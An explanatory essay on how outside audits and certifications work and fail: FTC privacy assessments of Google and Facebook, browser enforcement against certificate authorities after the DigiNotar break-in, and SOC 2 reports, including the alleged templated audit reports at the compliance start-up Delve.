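In *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018), Megan Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, examined the public versions of the Google and Facebook assessments. She argued that an assessment based on management's assertions can be circular, because management asserts that its programme is reasonable and the assessor certifies the programme on the strength of that assertion. She borrowed a security expert's comparison, in which the company designs its own high-jump bar and the certifier confirms that it cleared the bar.

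Google's assessment covered seven points, including whether it had a written privacy programme, whether employees worked on it and whether the company had a process for assessing risks. A company could satisfy most of these without changing how it used anyone's data. The accounting profession had already published detailed privacy criteria, the Generally Accepted Privacy Principles, but its rules only recommended them, and both companies used customised lists instead. Gray found no sign that the assessors had mapped where users' data went or compared the companies' practices with their executives' public promises. Google's first assessment covered a period in which the FTC was investigating it for tracking users of Apple's Safari browser, but the public version does not mention the case.

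Some of the missing material may be in passages that the FTC blacked out. The charge of circularity is also slightly overstated, because assessors had to test the controls as well as read management's claims. Gray herself wrote that a properly designed attestation, with enough detail, would look much like an audit. Her evidence is strongest on the choice of criteria, which the orders left to the companies. A company could even change the standard between assessments, and Facebook did, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*.

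There is a reasonable case for the assessments as the FTC ordered them. The agency had a small budget, and one of its officials expected a single assessment to take up to six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which the company would pay. The orders also required companies to keep the documents behind each assessment and answer FTC questions within ten days, so the agency could investigate further. In 2018 a spokesman said the commission believed the audits worked. But those powers are useful only if someone has doubts, and a clean report from a well-known firm tends to remove them. Hoofnagle, in *Assessing the FTC's Privacy Assessments*, argues that policymakers mistook the assessments for formal audits, which let both the FTC and the companies present them as more rigorous than they were.

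A clean assessment could protect the company. In a 2015 case against LifeLock, an identity-protection firm, one FTC commissioner dissented, arguing that the agency should not fault data security that an outside assessor had approved. Gray wanted the FTC to state that an assessment is no defence. She also proposed that the FTC hire and direct the assessors at the companies' expense, and that it publish more of what the assessors wrote.

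### The 2019 order and Facebook's new assessor

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new order, which took effect in 2020. The assessor must now do its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and must not rely primarily on what management asserts (FTC, 2019). Facebook still hires and pays the assessor, but may not mislead it. The FTC already had to approve the choice of assessor. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) also lets it remove the assessor and gives the Justice Department a right of approval. The assessor also reports every quarter to a committee of independent directors, according to Hunton's *FTC Announces Record-Breaking Facebook Settlement Order*.

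*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019) attributes the violations directly to Facebook's advertising business, which profits from collecting data about users' behaviour. If so, a better check on privacy procedures would leave the main cause in place.

The first assessor under the new order was Protiviti, a consulting firm. In July 2021 it found "gaps and weaknesses" in Facebook's privacy programme, Insurance Journal (2023) reported. Protiviti also credited Facebook with some improvements, such as obtaining consent before using facial recognition, according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*. In *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, Facebook's privacy chief, Protti (2021), said publicly that the FTC agreement had improved "virtually every aspect" of the company's approach to privacy.

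Protiviti's report was more critical than PwC's 2017 report, but the new rules may not be the only reason. The assessor was different, Facebook was under far more scrutiny, and PwC had already become critical under the old rules. The FTC was able to use the new report, citing Protiviti's findings in 2023 when it proposed to tighten the order against Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company. Under the proposal, Meta could not release any new or modified product until the assessor was satisfied with its privacy programme, according to Fortune's *Breaking down the FTC's bombshell Meta accusations* (2023). An assessor that Meta pays could then block the release of Meta's products, and would face much greater pressure from its client.

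Meta called the FTC's claims baseless and went to court. A lower court dismissed its challenge, an appeals court revived it, and in April 2026 the US government was opposing Meta's renewed request to halt the proceedings, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). Meta argues that only the federal court that approved the settlement can change it, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

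### Public criteria in Europe and California

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, provides for privacy certificates under public supervision. Under Article 42, private organisations may draft the criteria, but a national data protection authority or the European Data Protection Board, which brings those authorities together, must approve them. Certification is voluntary, lasts at most three years and covers particular uses of personal data rather than a whole company. Article 43 requires the certification body to hold accreditation from the data protection authority, the national accreditation body or both. TRUSTe faced no comparable sanctions, but under the GDPR an authority can order a certification body to withdraw a certificate and can fine it up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching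 its duties.

Luxembourg's authority adopted the first national GDPR certification scheme in May 2022, four years after the regulation took effect, and based it partly on the accountants' assurance standard, ISAE 3000. The first EU-wide seal, Europrivacy, received approval that October. Few companies obtained certificates in the years that followed. A certificate brings little legal benefit because it does not reduce a company's responsibility under the GDPR, although an authority must take it into account when deciding on a fine. No gatekeeper requires one across the market.

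California has made its audits compulsory. The state's privacy agency adopted rules on cybersecurity audits and risk assessments in July 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. The audit rules apply to businesses that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information, and to larger businesses that handle the data of at least 250,000 consumers or households, or sensitive data on at least 50,000 consumers. The deadline for the first audit report depends on annual revenue:

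- over $100 million: 1 April 2028
- $50 million to $100 million: 1 April 2029
- under $50 million: 1 April 2030

After that, audits are annual. The rules list the parts of a security programme that an auditor must consider where they apply, such as encryption, multi-factor authentication and control over who can access personal data. As in the 2019 Facebook order, the auditor's findings may not rely primarily on management's assertions. An employee can be the auditor if he or she is independent of the security programme and reports to an executive who does not run it. The business sends the agency a signed certification that it completed the audit, but sends the report only if the agency asks for it.

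Businesses can do the risk assessments themselves, without an outside auditor. They must weigh the benefits of certain uses of personal data, such as selling it, against the risks to consumers' privacy. They must do this before starting any new use of this kind, and by 31 December 2027 for ongoing uses that began before 2026. They must send the first summaries to the agency by 1 April 2028.

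## Website certificates: audits enforced by browsers

A privacy seal could only influence visitors who noticed it. Website certificates work differently, because the visitor's browser checks them automatically and shows a warning if a check fails. A certificate is a small file that links a website's address to a cryptographic key, and the organisation that issues it is a certification authority. The process has four steps:

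1. The owner of example.com generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and sends the public one to an authority.
2. The authority checks that the applicant controls example.com, then signs a certificate linking that address to the public key.
3. When someone visits the site, the browser traces the signature back to a "root" certificate on a list of trusted authorities that comes with the browser or operating system.
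4. The site proves that it holds the private key, and the browser opens an encrypted connection.

Any authority on the list can normally sign a certificate for any address. Even if the owner of example.com chooses a careful authority, a careless one could give an impostor a certificate for the same address. If the impostor can also redirect internet traffic, visitors will send their passwords to the wrong computer while the browser reports a secure connection. *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, reported that hundreds of companies provided certificates and that, apart from the conditions browser makers set, supervision of them was limited.

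### From a shopping seal to a condition of entry

The accountants' criteria for certification authorities grew out of an unsuccessful consumer product. In 1997 the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart launched WebTrust, a seal for online shops. An accountant reviewed a shop's business practices and how it handled transactions and protected information, and returned at least every 90 days, according to InternetNews' *Grant Thornton Offering CPA WebTrust Service*. In studies the AICPA had commissioned, nearly half of online users said an accountant's seal would make them more likely to buy, the Journal of Accountancy reported. But few shops bought the seal. Accounting Today's *WebTrust* attributes this to credit cards, which already limited shoppers' losses.

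In August 2000 the AICPA and CICA published *WebTrust for Certification Authorities*. (Other parts of WebTrust fed into the Trust Services Criteria.) The new version was in greater demand because Microsoft was requiring such assurance from certification authorities, according to Accounting Today. Entrust.net was one of the first to obtain the seal. In a press release carried by Supply & Demand Chain Executive, a partner at its auditor, Deloitte & Touche, said Entrust had "raised the bar for other Certification Authorities".

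European certificate authorities could instead use criteria from ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. ETSI TS 101 456 covered "qualified" certificates, which people use for electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones. ETSI TS 102 042 covered other types, including website certificates. In 2005, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, adopted a policy that accepted audits against WebTrust or ETSI criteria.

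No general law required these audits for ordinary website certificates, but an authority missing from the major lists could hardly sell certificates, because visitors to its customers' websites would see warnings. The authority still chose and paid the auditor.

### The DigiNotar break-in

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that began in 1998 as a venture of notaries. It sold website certificates, qualified certificates and certificates for Dutch government services. In 2011 an intruder took over its systems. Fox-IT, a Dutch security company, investigated the intrusion and published its final report as *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012).

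The intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June, reached the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first forged certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, after staff repaired a routine test that compared issued certificates with office records. It revoked the forgeries it found and hired a security firm. Its government contract required it to report serious incidents, but it kept the break-in quiet.

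DigiNotar had missed a forged certificate that was valid for every address ending in google.com. From 4 August, attackers used it on a large scale to intercept traffic between Google and people in Iran. Fox-IT found that browsers at 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran, had checked the certificate's validity with DigiNotar's server. This count is only a rough guide to the number of victims, because several people can share an address and some old browsers never made the check.

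On 28 August a customer of an Iranian internet provider posted on a Google help forum about a warning from the Chrome browser. Chrome ran an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites, and the certificate it received had failed. An ordinary browser check would have accepted the certificate. Chrome would have accepted it too if the attackers had targeted a small company's website, so the discovery depended partly on their choice of target.

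Fox-IT identified 531 forged certificates, for names including Facebook, Skype and the CIA. It could not rule out others, because the intruder had tampered with logs stored on the certificate servers. Google, Mozilla and Microsoft responded within days of the forum post. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and most browser makers that still accepted the company then removed it. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

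### What the audit had covered

DigiNotar had a valid audit certificate throughout. PricewaterhouseCoopers' *Certificate* (2010), dated 1 November 2010, states that the company's management system for issuing certificates complied with both ETSI standards. The audit certificate was valid for three years, subject to yearly checks. The last audit report before the break-in was dated March 2011.

Fox-IT's interim report described basic weaknesses, which SANS's *Updated DigiNotar SSL Incident Response Report* lists:

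- All the certificate servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single username and password opened all of them.
- The password was weak.
- The software on the public web servers was out of date.
- DigiNotar had no secure central log of network activity.

The servers examined also had no antivirus software. An opinion piece in Computable (2011), a Dutch trade magazine, listed weaknesses from Fox-IT's report and argued that the yearly audit should have found them all, because each breached ETSI TS 101 456.

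The Dutch telecommunications regulator, OPTA, supervised qualified certificates but not ordinary website certificates. It ended DigiNotar's registration, and the bankrupt company's receiver objected that the audits had never flagged the shared Windows domain or the lack of central logging. OPTA's *Beslissing op bezwaar beëindiging registratie Diginotar* (2012) rejected the objection. OPTA reasoned that an auditor's silence about a security measure does not show that the measure meets the standard. It found that DigiNotar had breached the ETSI clause on access rights and separation of roles. It also said it would have reached the same conclusion about the antivirus and logging failures even if there had been no break-in.

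The criteria therefore covered at least some of the weaknesses that the intruder exploited. The audit's scope is harder to establish. It included qualified certificates, and the server that issued them shared the vulnerable domain with the other servers. It also included "extended validation" website certificates, which involve stricter identity checks. But the forged Google certificate was an ordinary one, and PwC's document does not make clear whether the audit covered those.

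DigiNotar was failing criteria that its auditor had certified it as meeting, so the problem was more than checkbox compliance. PwC may have examined the systems too lightly, DigiNotar may have misled the firm, or conditions may have worsened after March. Fox-IT investigated the intrusion rather than PwC's work, so its findings do not show which explanation is right.

Some evidence suggests that light audits were at least possible. *De zaak 'DigiNotar'* (Dirkx, 2012), a report from the Dutch government's audit service, found that public supervisors relied heavily on the auditor and gave little weight to whether it had tested the technology or mainly reviewed management procedures. Audits of certification authorities were always announced in advance, and OPTA had not yet asked for the March report when the crisis began.

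Participants on Mozilla's public mailing list discussed DigiNotar's auditor, PwC, that September. *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability* (Schultze, 2011) opened with the question of whether Mozilla would continue to accept PwC's audits. Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla replied "TBD" (to be determined). One participant, a former auditor, doubted that outsiders could assess an auditor's work. Another proposed suspending an auditor for six months if a client was compromised after passing an audit, for a year the second time and for life the third. That would punish some careful auditors along with the careless ones. Schultze suggested requiring more of the underlying audit documents instead of a one-page statement.

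### Common rules and public logs

Browser makers and certification authorities had been meeting since 2005 in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body that writes rules for certificates. In November 2011 the Forum adopted the Baseline Requirements, its first minimum rules for all publicly trusted website certificates. Work on them had started before the DigiNotar break-in, and they took effect in July 2012. They specify, for example, how an authority must check that an applicant controls an address and how quickly it must revoke a faulty certificate. The Forum added network security rules in 2013. WebTrust and ETSI then built the Forum's rules into their audits, so the accountants and the European standards body no longer decided alone what auditors tested.

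Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency, which gives outsiders evidence independent of the auditor. An authority submits each certificate to public logs, which anyone can search and which are designed so that nobody can delete an entry unnoticed. The log returns a signed receipt, and the browser rejects a certificate that lacks the necessary receipts. Chrome has required these receipts for all new website certificates since 2018. Someone with a forged google.com certificate must now either log it, where Google can see it, or have the browser reject it.

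The logs do not stop an authority from issuing a bad certificate, and the owner of a small site may not monitor them. They also contain no information about an authority's passwords or network, so audits are still needed.

### WoSign and the rejection of an auditor

In 2016 Mozilla investigated two certificate authorities, WoSign in China and StartCom in Israel, which WoSign had bought without telling Mozilla. Authorities had to stop issuing certificates based on SHA-1, an ageing cryptographic method, at the end of 2015. Mozilla concluded that the two companies had kept issuing them after the deadline and had backdated them. The Register (2016) reported that one piece of evidence was a StartCom certificate that appeared in a public log in June 2016. A late log entry does not prove backdating, since anyone can submit an old certificate, but Mozilla had other technical evidence.

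Mozilla also found that WoSign's auditor, the Hong Kong office of EY (Ernst & Young), had "failed to detect multiple issues they should have detected". According to SecurityWeek, Mozilla announced that Firefox would reject certificates the two companies issued after 21 October 2016, and that it would no longer accept audits from EY Hong Kong. The ban applied only to that office, not EY's worldwide network, so it was a modest penalty for a Big Four firm, but no Common Criteria laboratory is known to have received a comparable one.

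Google and Apple also acted against WoSign and StartCom. In *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates*, Whalley (2016) explained for Google that an authority that breaks the rules can endanger every web user. Mozilla left older certificates working for a time so that websites could switch. The PKI Consortium (2016), an industry group, noted that the two companies could apply again from June 2017 if they changed their operations, policies and audits.

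### Symantec and Entrust

Unlike WoSign, a fairly small authority, Symantec was one of the largest. In 2015 Google found in the public logs that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec said it had been testing its systems. After an outside researcher found more improper certificates in early 2017, Google concluded that Symantec had let partner companies issue at least 30,000 certificates without proper oversight. Symantec called this exaggerated and said only 127 certificates were wrongly issued. It sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, that year, and Chrome phased out the old Symantec certificates by October 2018. The transition was long because removing such a large authority at once would have broken a considerable part of the web.

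Entrust, whose auditor had once praised it for raising standards, lost its place among the authorities browsers trust in 2024. Google dropped it first, citing six years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve, and Mozilla followed. Nobody had used forged Entrust certificates to spy on users. In one dispute, thousands of certificates lacked a required link to a policy document, and Entrust was slow to revoke them, arguing that the error posed no security risk and revocation would disrupt customers. Browser makers were more concerned that an authority that missed deadlines over a harmless error might also miss them in an emergency. Entrust sold its public certificate business in 2025.

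### Why the browsers could enforce the rules

Browser makers act for the people who rely on certificates, and those people can do little to protect themselves, as Hoogstraaten and colleagues point out. Certificate authorities' fees do not fund the browsers, so a browser maker loses little income by removing an authority. Browser makers can also check an auditor's conclusion against their own evidence. A certificate must be shown to visitors to work, which makes public logging easy and practical. The FTC had less evidence for checking PwC's assessments of Facebook, because most of what Facebook did with personal data happened out of sight.

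Browser makers also have power over the criteria. Forum rules need the support of two-thirds of the voting authorities and a majority of the voting browser makers, but a browser maker can set stricter conditions for its own list. In 2019 most authorities voted down a proposal to limit certificate lifetimes to about 13 months. Apple imposed the limit anyway in 2020, other browser makers followed, and the authorities had to comply. In 2025 the Forum approved lowering the limit in stages to 47 days by 2029.

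Browser enforcement lets a few companies, most of them American, close a business or disrupt a country's public services without a decision by a court or legislature. When the DigiNotar crisis threatened Dutch government websites, the government had to ask Microsoft to delay a software update in the Netherlands. Dirkx counts Microsoft's agreement to wait a week among the successes of the response, but it also shows how dependent the government was on Microsoft. Google also has a conflict of interest, since it makes the most widely used browser and has run its own certification authority since 2017.

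The European Union moved to limit this power in 2024, when it adopted a regulation requiring browsers to recognise qualified website certificates, which nationally supervised authorities issue. Hundreds of security researchers had warned that an earlier draft would prevent browsers from removing an unsafe authority. The final text lets a browser maker take precautionary measures when it has substantiated concerns about a security breach, provided that it notifies regulators. A pattern of missed deadlines like Entrust's might not meet that test.

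## Cloud services: from SAS 70 to automated SOC 2 reports

Cloud customers have no equivalent of the browser makers. A company that keeps its payroll or customer records on a provider's computers cannot inspect those computers, and no software warns it when the provider's controls fail. It relies on its contract and on whatever report the provider's auditor has signed. In the United States, this is usually a SOC 2 report, which developed from SAS 70, a standard that accountants wrote for other accountants.

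### SAS 70 and its use as a badge

The AICPA issued Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70 (SAS 70) in 1992 to deal with outsourcing. Suppose 500 companies use the same firm to run their payroll. Wages are a large item in each company's accounts, so its auditor needs evidence that the payroll firm calculates them correctly. Without a shared report, hundreds of auditors might visit the same office and ask the same questions. Under SAS 70, the payroll firm could hire one auditor to examine its controls and write a report that all 500 companies' auditors could use.

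A Type I report covered the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covered whether the controls had worked over a period, often six months or more, and listed the auditor's tests and results. The payroll firm chose its own control objectives. This did little harm while the readers were auditors, who could see whether the objectives covered the figures they cared about.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, greatly increased demand for SAS 70 reports. It requires managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year, and auditors of larger companies to give an opinion on those controls. Because a company remains responsible for processes that its suppliers run, listed companies began asking their suppliers for Type II reports. Auditors still use the successor to these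 reports in the same way. KPMG's *Beyond compliance* notes that as companies move their accounting software to the cloud, such reports often replace the testing that auditors used to do on the companies' own systems.

Many data centres and hosting companies also advertised themselves as "SAS 70 certified", although the AICPA issued no such certificate and the standard did not list security measures that a company had to have in place. A hosting company could choose objectives about door locks and backup power, leave out its network, and still receive a clean opinion. In 2010 the research firm Gartner warned buyers that a SAS 70 report did not prove that a provider was secure. By then many of the people relying on SAS 70 were purchasing managers who had seen the term on a website but had not read the report.

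### SOC 1, SOC 2 and SOC 3

The AICPA responded by separating the financial use from the security use. A new attestation standard, SSAE 16, replaced SAS 70 for service auditors' reports from June 2011. It required the supplier's management to sign a written assertion about its controls, which made management's responsibility for them explicit. SSAE 18 replaced it in 2017. The AICPA also introduced three kinds of report under the name SOC, which now stands for System and Organization Controls:

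- SOC 1 covers controls that affect customers' financial reporting. It is the direct successor to SAS 70, and the supplier still chooses the control objectives. TXCPA's *Enhancing the Value of SOC Reports During a Pandemic* (2021) lists compliance with Sarbanes-Oxley among its main uses.
- SOC 2 covers security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, in any combination. The AICPA sets the criteria. Only readers who know enough about the service to understand the report are supposed to receive it.
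- SOC 3 covers the same ground as SOC 2 in a short public version without the detailed test results.

The criteria for SOC 2 and SOC 3 are older than the reports. In 1999 the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart launched SysTrust, a service in which an accountant reported on whether a computer system was reliable. In 2003 they combined its criteria with those of WebTrust, their seal for online shops, to form what became the Trust Services Criteria. The AICPA proposed the basis of the current version in September 2016, according to IAS Plus' *Proposed Revision of Trust Services Criteria* (2017), and adopted it in 2017.

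That version has 33 criteria for a SOC 2 security examination, and about half of them concern how well management runs the company. These 17 criteria come from a general framework for internal control that American companies already used for financial reporting, and they cover matters such as board oversight, ethical values and risk assessment. The other 16 are closer to what a buyer might expect, such as who can log in, how the company detects attacks and how it tests software changes.

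### A SOC 2 examination step by step

Take again the storage firm that advertises its service as secure.

1. **Scope.** The firm decides which system and which of the five categories the report will cover. Nearly every SOC 2 report includes security. The firm might choose security alone, for its main service, and leave out a newer product. If it rents servers from a larger cloud company, it can "carve out" that company's controls. The auditor then does not test them, and a customer who wants to know about them has to read the larger company's own report.
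2. **System description.** Management describes the service, the people and software behind it, and what the firm has promised its customers. The AICPA publishes a list of what the description must contain. Management also signs an assertion that the description is accurate and the controls are adequate.
3. **Controls.** Management chooses a set of controls to meet each criterion. The central criterion on access asks for protection sufficient "to meet the entity's objectives", and those objectives come largely from the firm's own promises. The AICPA adds "points of focus" as guidance, but a company need not satisfy each one. Our storage firm might decide to close departing employees' accounts within one working day. A competitor might allow five.
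4. **Testing.** In a Type 1 examination, the auditor judges whether the controls are suitably designed and in place on one date. In a Type 2 examination, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months. The tests include questioning staff, watching them work, inspecting records and repeating a control to see if it gives the same result. If 80 employees left during the period, the auditor might check 25 of them.
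5. **Exceptions.** Suppose that two of those 25 accounts stayed open for a week. The auditor records this as an exception next to the control, and management can add an explanation.
6. **Opinion.** The auditor decides whether the exceptions are serious enough that the firm failed a criterion. If a monthly review of accounts would have caught the two late closures, and nobody had used the accounts in the meantime, the auditor could reasonably give a clean opinion. Otherwise the opinion might be qualified.

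A report can therefore contain both a clean opinion and a long list of exceptions, which readers will see only if they read the test results.

### What a buyer can infer

SOC 2 is an examination by a certified public accountant (CPA). Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, stressed in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that it is not a certification, and pointed out that it offers the same level of assurance as a financial audit. However, the level of assurance does not indicate how hard the service would be to break into.

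A buyer can infer from a clean Type 2 report that the company had the controls it described, that they were reasonable for the promises it had made, and that they worked well enough during the stated months. A Type 1 report does not show whether the controls kept working. Neither type shows that the service would withstand a skilled attacker, or that the company has kept up its controls since the time the report covers. A buyer also cannot assume that two companies with clean reports are equally secure, because each chose its own scope and controls.

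The buyer may also have to do part of the work. SOC reports usually list controls that customers have to run themselves, such as removing former employees from the service, but a buyer who doesn't read the report may not know the list exists. According to Forvis Mazars' *SOC Audit Using Third Party Assurance Together* (2026), financial regulators expect customers to comply with these lists.

Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* suggests that a buyer ask whether the systems it depends on are in scope or carved out, how old the testing is, what has changed since, how independent the auditor was, and whether the findings make sense. These are sensible questions, but a company with 200 suppliers is unlikely to ask them of each one.

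### ISO/IEC 27001, STAR and FedRAMP

Cloud buyers can also ask for evidence from other schemes, which differ mainly in who defines adequate security and how much of the evidence the buyer can see.

| Scheme | Who sets the requirements | Who checks | What the buyer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The AICPA sets criteria, and the company chooses controls | A CPA firm | A detailed report, usually under a confidentiality agreement |
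| ISO/IEC 27001 | Two international standards bodies, with room for the company to exclude controls | A certification body | A certificate |
| STAR level 1 | The Cloud Security Alliance | Nobody outside the company | The company's answers, on a public website |
| STAR level 2 | The Cloud Security Alliance | A CPA firm or certification body | A public entry, with more detail on request |
| FedRAMP | The US government | An independent assessor, then a government agency | A public listing, with the full file open to agencies |

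ISO/IEC 27001 is more common outside the United States. It requires a company to run a system for identifying and treating security risks. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls, and the company must justify any it leaves out. The certificate lasts three years, with yearly checks. A buyer learns less from it than from a SOC 2 report, because the company doesn't normally share the certifier's detailed findings.

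The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, opened its STAR registry in 2011. At level 1, a provider fills in a long questionnaire about its security and publishes the answers. No one audits the answers, but anyone can read them and compare providers without signing anything, and any false answers are on the public record. At level 2, an outside auditor checks the provider against the Alliance's list of cloud controls, usually as an extension of a SOC 2 examination or an ISO/IEC 27001 audit.

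FedRAMP, which the US government also started in 2011, is the strictest of the four on content. The government, as the customer, specifies the controls, more than 300 of them for systems of moderate sensitivity. The provider normally pays the assessor, but a government official reads the evidence and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. After approval, providers must keep submitting vulnerability scan results. The process has often taken more than a year, which put off smaller companies. In 2025 the programme began testing a redesign, FedRAMP 20x, that replaces much of the written evidence with automated checks. Few private buyers are large enough to get the same treatment from providers.

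### Procurement, compliance software and cheap audits

No law generally requires a SOC 2 report, but large customers refuse to sign a contract without one. In June 2026, the compliance software company Scytale hired billboards and an LED truck during New York's tech week to tell start-ups that a potential customer had just asked for a SOC 2 report they did not have (Constantin, 2026, *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing*). The demand also spreads down the supply chain. *Delve into compliance theatre*, an episode of the Complex Systems podcast, calls such requirements "intentionally viral". One of the SOC 2 criteria is that a company manages the risks from its suppliers, and the easiest way to show this is to collect their SOC 2 reports.

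A start-up in this position needs the report soon to close a sale. If the customer's purchasing department checks only that a report exists, the start-up gains nothing commercially from a more thorough audit.

From the late 2010s, companies such as Vanta and Drata began selling software to help clients prepare for SOC 2 audits. The software connects to a client's cloud accounts and staff records and checks, for example, whether every laptop has an encrypted disk. It also supplies template policies and a standard list of controls, and collects the evidence in one place for the auditor. This saves auditors from gathering screenshots and spreadsheets by hand. It also allows more complete checks. If 80 employees leave a company, the software can check all of them, where an auditor would have sampled 25.

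The trouble comes from how some vendors sell it. Dozens of vendors now exist, and some promise "compliance" within weeks or even hours, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*. Most are not CPA firms and cannot sign a report, so some have built networks of accountancy firms, often small ones, and send clients to them. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said of the resulting reports, "You can compare any five of their reports, and they're all exactly the same". The vendors answer that they have made SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. O'Brien and the article's other critics work for firms that are losing business to cheaper competitors, which is a reason to give somewhat less weight to their opinion of those competitors' quality. But anyone who has five of the reports can check whether they are the same.

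These networks also change whom the auditor has to please. An auditor who gives one start-up a bad report risks one fee, while an auditor who annoys a software vendor may lose every client the vendor sends. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists terms in contracts between vendors and auditors that could threaten an auditor's independence or ability to follow the standards:

- The vendor sells the audit as part of a package and sets the auditor's fee.
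- The vendor fixes a deadline regardless of how much work the auditor thinks is necessary.
- The vendor has a right to observe the audit or sit in on the auditor's discussions with the client.
- The auditor has to pay the vendor for access to evidence.
- The two sides agree not to disparage each other, which could stop the auditor from telling the client about a problem with the software.

Under the AICPA's ethics code, an auditor who cannot reduce such threats to an acceptable level must decline the work. The AICPA's ethics staff published a longer paper on these arrangements in April 2026, when the subject was already in the news because of one vendor.

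### The Delve allegations

Two dropouts from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded Delve in 2023. The company sold compliance software that it advertised as AI-driven, went through the start-up programme Y Combinator, and reached a valuation of $300 million.

In late December 2025, several hundred Delve clients received an anonymous e-mail. It claimed that a Delve spreadsheet with links to clients' audit reports had been open to the public, and that Delve, not the auditors, had been writing the reports. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, confirmed the leak but told clients that it did not affect the validity of their reports, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. He blamed the leak on human error, described the linked reports as drafts, and called the e-mail's claims false.

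In March 2026 an anonymous writer who claimed to work for a former client published a long accusation with copies of the files. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleged that the company gave clients invented evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and wrote the auditors' conclusions for them. The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports by DeepDelver's count, and the main textual evidence is as follows:

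- The same awkward sentence about security software on employees' devices appeared in 493 of the 494.
- All 259 Type 2 reports had identical test procedures and conclusions.
- In all 259, the auditor could not test the response to security incidents "because there no security incidents reported", with the same word missing each time.
- All 259 listed cybersecurity insurance as a control, followed by a conclusion about something else.
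- Some drafts already contained the auditor's tests and final opinion although the client had not yet supplied a description of its company.

DeepDelver wrote that over 99% of Delve's clients in the previous six months had used one of two audit firms, Accorp or Gradient, and alleged that Delve's auditors approved its reports without independent checks. According to the post, Delve first offered the writer's employer a SOC 2 package for $15,000, then lowered the price to $6,000 and added ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. The post says the employer received only an automated scan instead of the penetration test.

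Delve's founders denied the allegations. In a video on 3 April, they called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", and Kaushik said the posts mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Y Combinator had already removed the company from its directory. Delve also said that its templates were only starting points, that it was dropping substandard audit firms from its network and that it would offer clients free re-audits. Kaushik conceded that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, according to a summary of press coverage by UDLAP, a Mexican university. No court or regulator is known to have ruled on the allegations.

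Some of the similarity is innocent, because clients of the same software often adopt the same policies and controls, and an audit firm can reasonably reuse its test procedures. Identical results are harder to explain. DeepDelver found that none of the reports recorded a security incident or a change in senior staff, though one would expect at least a few of the 259 companies to have had one or the other. Still, these were drafts, and a repeated typing error proves that somebody copied text but not that the auditors skipped the tests. To settle this, an investigator would need the auditors' working papers and the final signed reports.

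If the allegations are true, the reports were false, which is worse than checkbox compliance. Even if Delve's account is right, hundreds of companies may have had policies written by someone else that did not match how they worked. DeepDelver admits that the writer's employer knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because it had no time to rewrite them, and kept quiet when Delve's software repeated them in answers to customers. By this account, some large customers never opened the report. Others asked to see the penetration test, and the employer lost several deals because it could not answer their questions honestly.

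It took a leak to reveal that hundreds of SOC 2 reports shared the same text. A customer normally sees one supplier's report at a time and promises to keep it confidential, so nobody outside Delve and its auditors could notice the repetition. Website certificates, by contrast, go into public logs, where anyone can search and compare them.

A bad report can harm companies that had no part in writing it. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warned that companies that relied on flawed certifications might bear the legal liability. At least one listed company reportedly relied on a Delve report when it told investors that it had passed a SOC 2 Type 2 audit, according to Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication.

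### Peer review of the auditors

The accounting profession has its own way of comparing reports, called peer review. A US accountancy firm that carries out audits or examinations under AICPA standards normally has to undergo a review every three years, and most states make this a condition of its licence. The firm chooses and pays another accountancy firm to do the review, subject to approval by the programme's local administrator, often a state society of accountants. The reviewers study the firm's quality controls and a selection of its files from one year, and give a rating of pass, pass with deficiencies or fail. If the firm does SOC 2 work, the selection has to include some SOC engagements.

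A reviewer who reads only one SOC 2 file may find nothing wrong with it, because templated text becomes apparent only when files are compared. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a May 2026 AICPA alert to reviewers about this problem. Reviewers should ask how a firm uses compliance software, what business ties it has with vendors and whether its timetables are realistic. If the answers suggest a higher risk, reviewers will often need to pull about five SOC 2 files from different partners and compare the reports with one another and with the previous year's. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are warning signs.

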